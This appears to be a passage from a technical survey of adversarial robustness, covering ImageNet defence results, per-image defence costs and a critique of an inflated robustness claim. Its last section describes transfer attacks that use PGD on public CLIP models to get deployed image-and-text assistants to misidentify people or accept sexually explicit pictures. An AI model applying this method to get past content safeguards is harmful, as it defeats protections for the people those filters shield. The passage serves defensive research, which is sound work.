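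They tested two robust ResNet-50s on 5,000 ImageNet images at ε = 4/255, with the same nine attacks as on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 55.6% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| The same, with masking | 55.9% | 29.1% | 27.1% |
| More robust ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| The same, with masking | 64.1% | 37.4% | 35.5% |

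Under AutoAttack alone, the gains appeared to be almost three points. Under the full set of attacks, they shrank by about 70%, to 0.84 and 0.86 points, or 42 and 43 images. These gains may be real, since both systems classified the same images, but they are very small. Ranking the units with a faster method based on CLIP produced gains of only 0.56 and 0.68 points and lowered clean accuracy by more than a point.

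Better networks are also harder to improve by changing their predictions. The more robust ResNet-50 in the table classifies 64.1% of clean images correctly and 34.6% under attack, so attacks fool it on 29.5% of images. If a revising counter-sample corrects half of those, it can spoil up to about 43% of the correct predictions that survived the attack before it does more harm than good. Attacks fool AdvXL's largest network on only 12.9% of images, and 71.0% survive. A counter-sample that corrected half of the fooled images would have to spoil fewer than about 9% of the surviving predictions to improve accuracy.

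### What each defence costs per image

Adversarial training takes most of its extra computation before anyone uses the network. A counter-sample defence takes extra computation on every image.

| Defence | Passes needed to classify or check one image | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 1 forward | 1× |
| Neuron masking | 2 forward | 2× |
| Anti-adversary layer, K steps | K + 1 forward, K backward | 8× at K = 2 |
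| Bokobza and Mirsky's counter-samples | 11 forward, 10 backward | Not measured |
| Hedge defence | 21 forward, 20 backward | 46× |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 40 steps, each using several copies | 407× |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | Up to about 1,200 forward and backward | Not measured |
| DiffPure | 150 through the diffusion model, 1 through the classifier | Not measured |
| Denoised smoothing, with its guarantee | Often 10,000 or more through each | Not measured |

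Counting passes gives a rough estimate of the slowdown, since a backward pass that only computes gradients for the pixels takes about as long as a forward pass. By this estimate, the anti-adversary layer makes inference 5 times slower and the hedge defence makes it 41 times slower. Croce and colleagues measured slowdowns of 8 and 46 times on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's passes take much longer than the classifier's because its diffusion model is far larger than a ResNet-50.

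A larger robust network is often a better use of computation than a counter-sample. A vision transformer performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each patch of the image. ViT-B/16 has 87 million parameters and divides an image into 196 patches, so it needs about 17 billion multiplications, compared with about 4 billion for a ResNet-50. Replacing the 2020 ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 takes about four times the computation per image, half the slowdown of the anti-adversary layer, and raises robust accuracy from 34.6% to 53.5%. Some of that gain comes from better training, which the user also gets by switching networks.

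The record network, ViT-g/14, needs about 580 billion multiplications per image on the 336-pixel pictures used in the last stage of its training, around 140 times as many as a ResNet-50. That is more than the hedge defence would need on a ResNet-50, but far less than DiffPure needs.

### A claim of 50% accuracy at 96/255

In *Robust and Efficient Interference Neural Networks for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Xiong, Liu and Xiong (2023) claim about 50% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 96/255, which goes far beyond these records. This budget is 24 times the usual one. They trained the network in 30 hours on one desktop computer. For comparison, they cite an earlier adversarial training run that took 94 hours on 128 data-centre graphics cards.

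The defence adds random noise and one of eight fixed background pictures to every image, both in training and at test time. The classified image is therefore a simple kind of counter-sample. The model is an ordinary ResNet-152 modified to have 8,000 labels, one for each combination of class and background. It is trained for four passes over the data, and the final prediction is a vote among the four versions saved after each pass.

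Xiong and colleagues explain the result with the rule that (x + δ) + y = x + (δ + y), where y is the background, which they say absorbs the attacker's change δ. But the grouping doesn't change the total that the network receives, so the rule doesn't explain why the network should respond to x and ignore δ. An attacker who knows the backgrounds can also choose δ to work with them.

Xiong and colleagues report only one attack, PGD with 500 steps. It used the weights from one training pass, while all four versions of the model voted on the final label, so the attack did not accurately represent the system it was meant to fool. The test also added noise, and they do not mention averaging gradients over it with EOT. They report no results for AutoAttack, query attacks or images transferred from the public ResNet-152 that they started with.

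Two of their own findings suggest that the attack was poor. Accuracy fell only slowly as the budget grew from 16/255 to 96/255, although a budget six times larger should help an attacker a great deal. Including the backgrounds and noise when computing the gradient also made almost no difference, so knowing about the defence barely helped the attack.

At 96/255, an attacker hardly needs a gradient. Moving each pixel value up to 96 levels towards mid-grey turns every value from 32 to 224 into the same grey, leaving only faint traces of the darkest and brightest areas. Probably no classifier could identify half of ImageNet's photographs from those traces. The 50% figure therefore probably reflects a weak attack, and it should not be compared with AdvXL's 71% at 4/255.

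### Attacks on deployed image-and-text models

Many people now ask general AI models questions about pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes attacks on six deployed models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The attackers did not have these models' weights, so they ran ordinary PGD on several public CLIP models at once to make a picture register as something else, then submitted the result to the deployed models.

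In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify a person or accept sexually explicit pictures, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. Real attackers could do better by trying several altered pictures in private and using the one that worked.

These are transfer attacks, so the first picture a model receives is already adversarial. A reinforcing counter-sample would strengthen the false reading, and a defence that misleads attackers through its scores would not help because the attack doesn't use them. The study rules out safety training and refusal training as remedies, because the model's answer is already faithful to what its encoder represents, and that representation is wrong. It concludes that the image encoder has to become robust, and calls that problem largely unsolved.

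Robust training gives partial protection. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models fitted with different image encoders. On one benchmark, a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder scored 75.5 on clean images and 28.4 under attack at 4/255. A model with the best AdvXL encoder scored 72.4 and 57.8. At 8/255, the scores under attack were 26.3 with CLIP and 45.3 with AdvXL.

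The study of deployed models recommends that companies not present a model's answers about pictures as authoritative until image encoders are much more robust.
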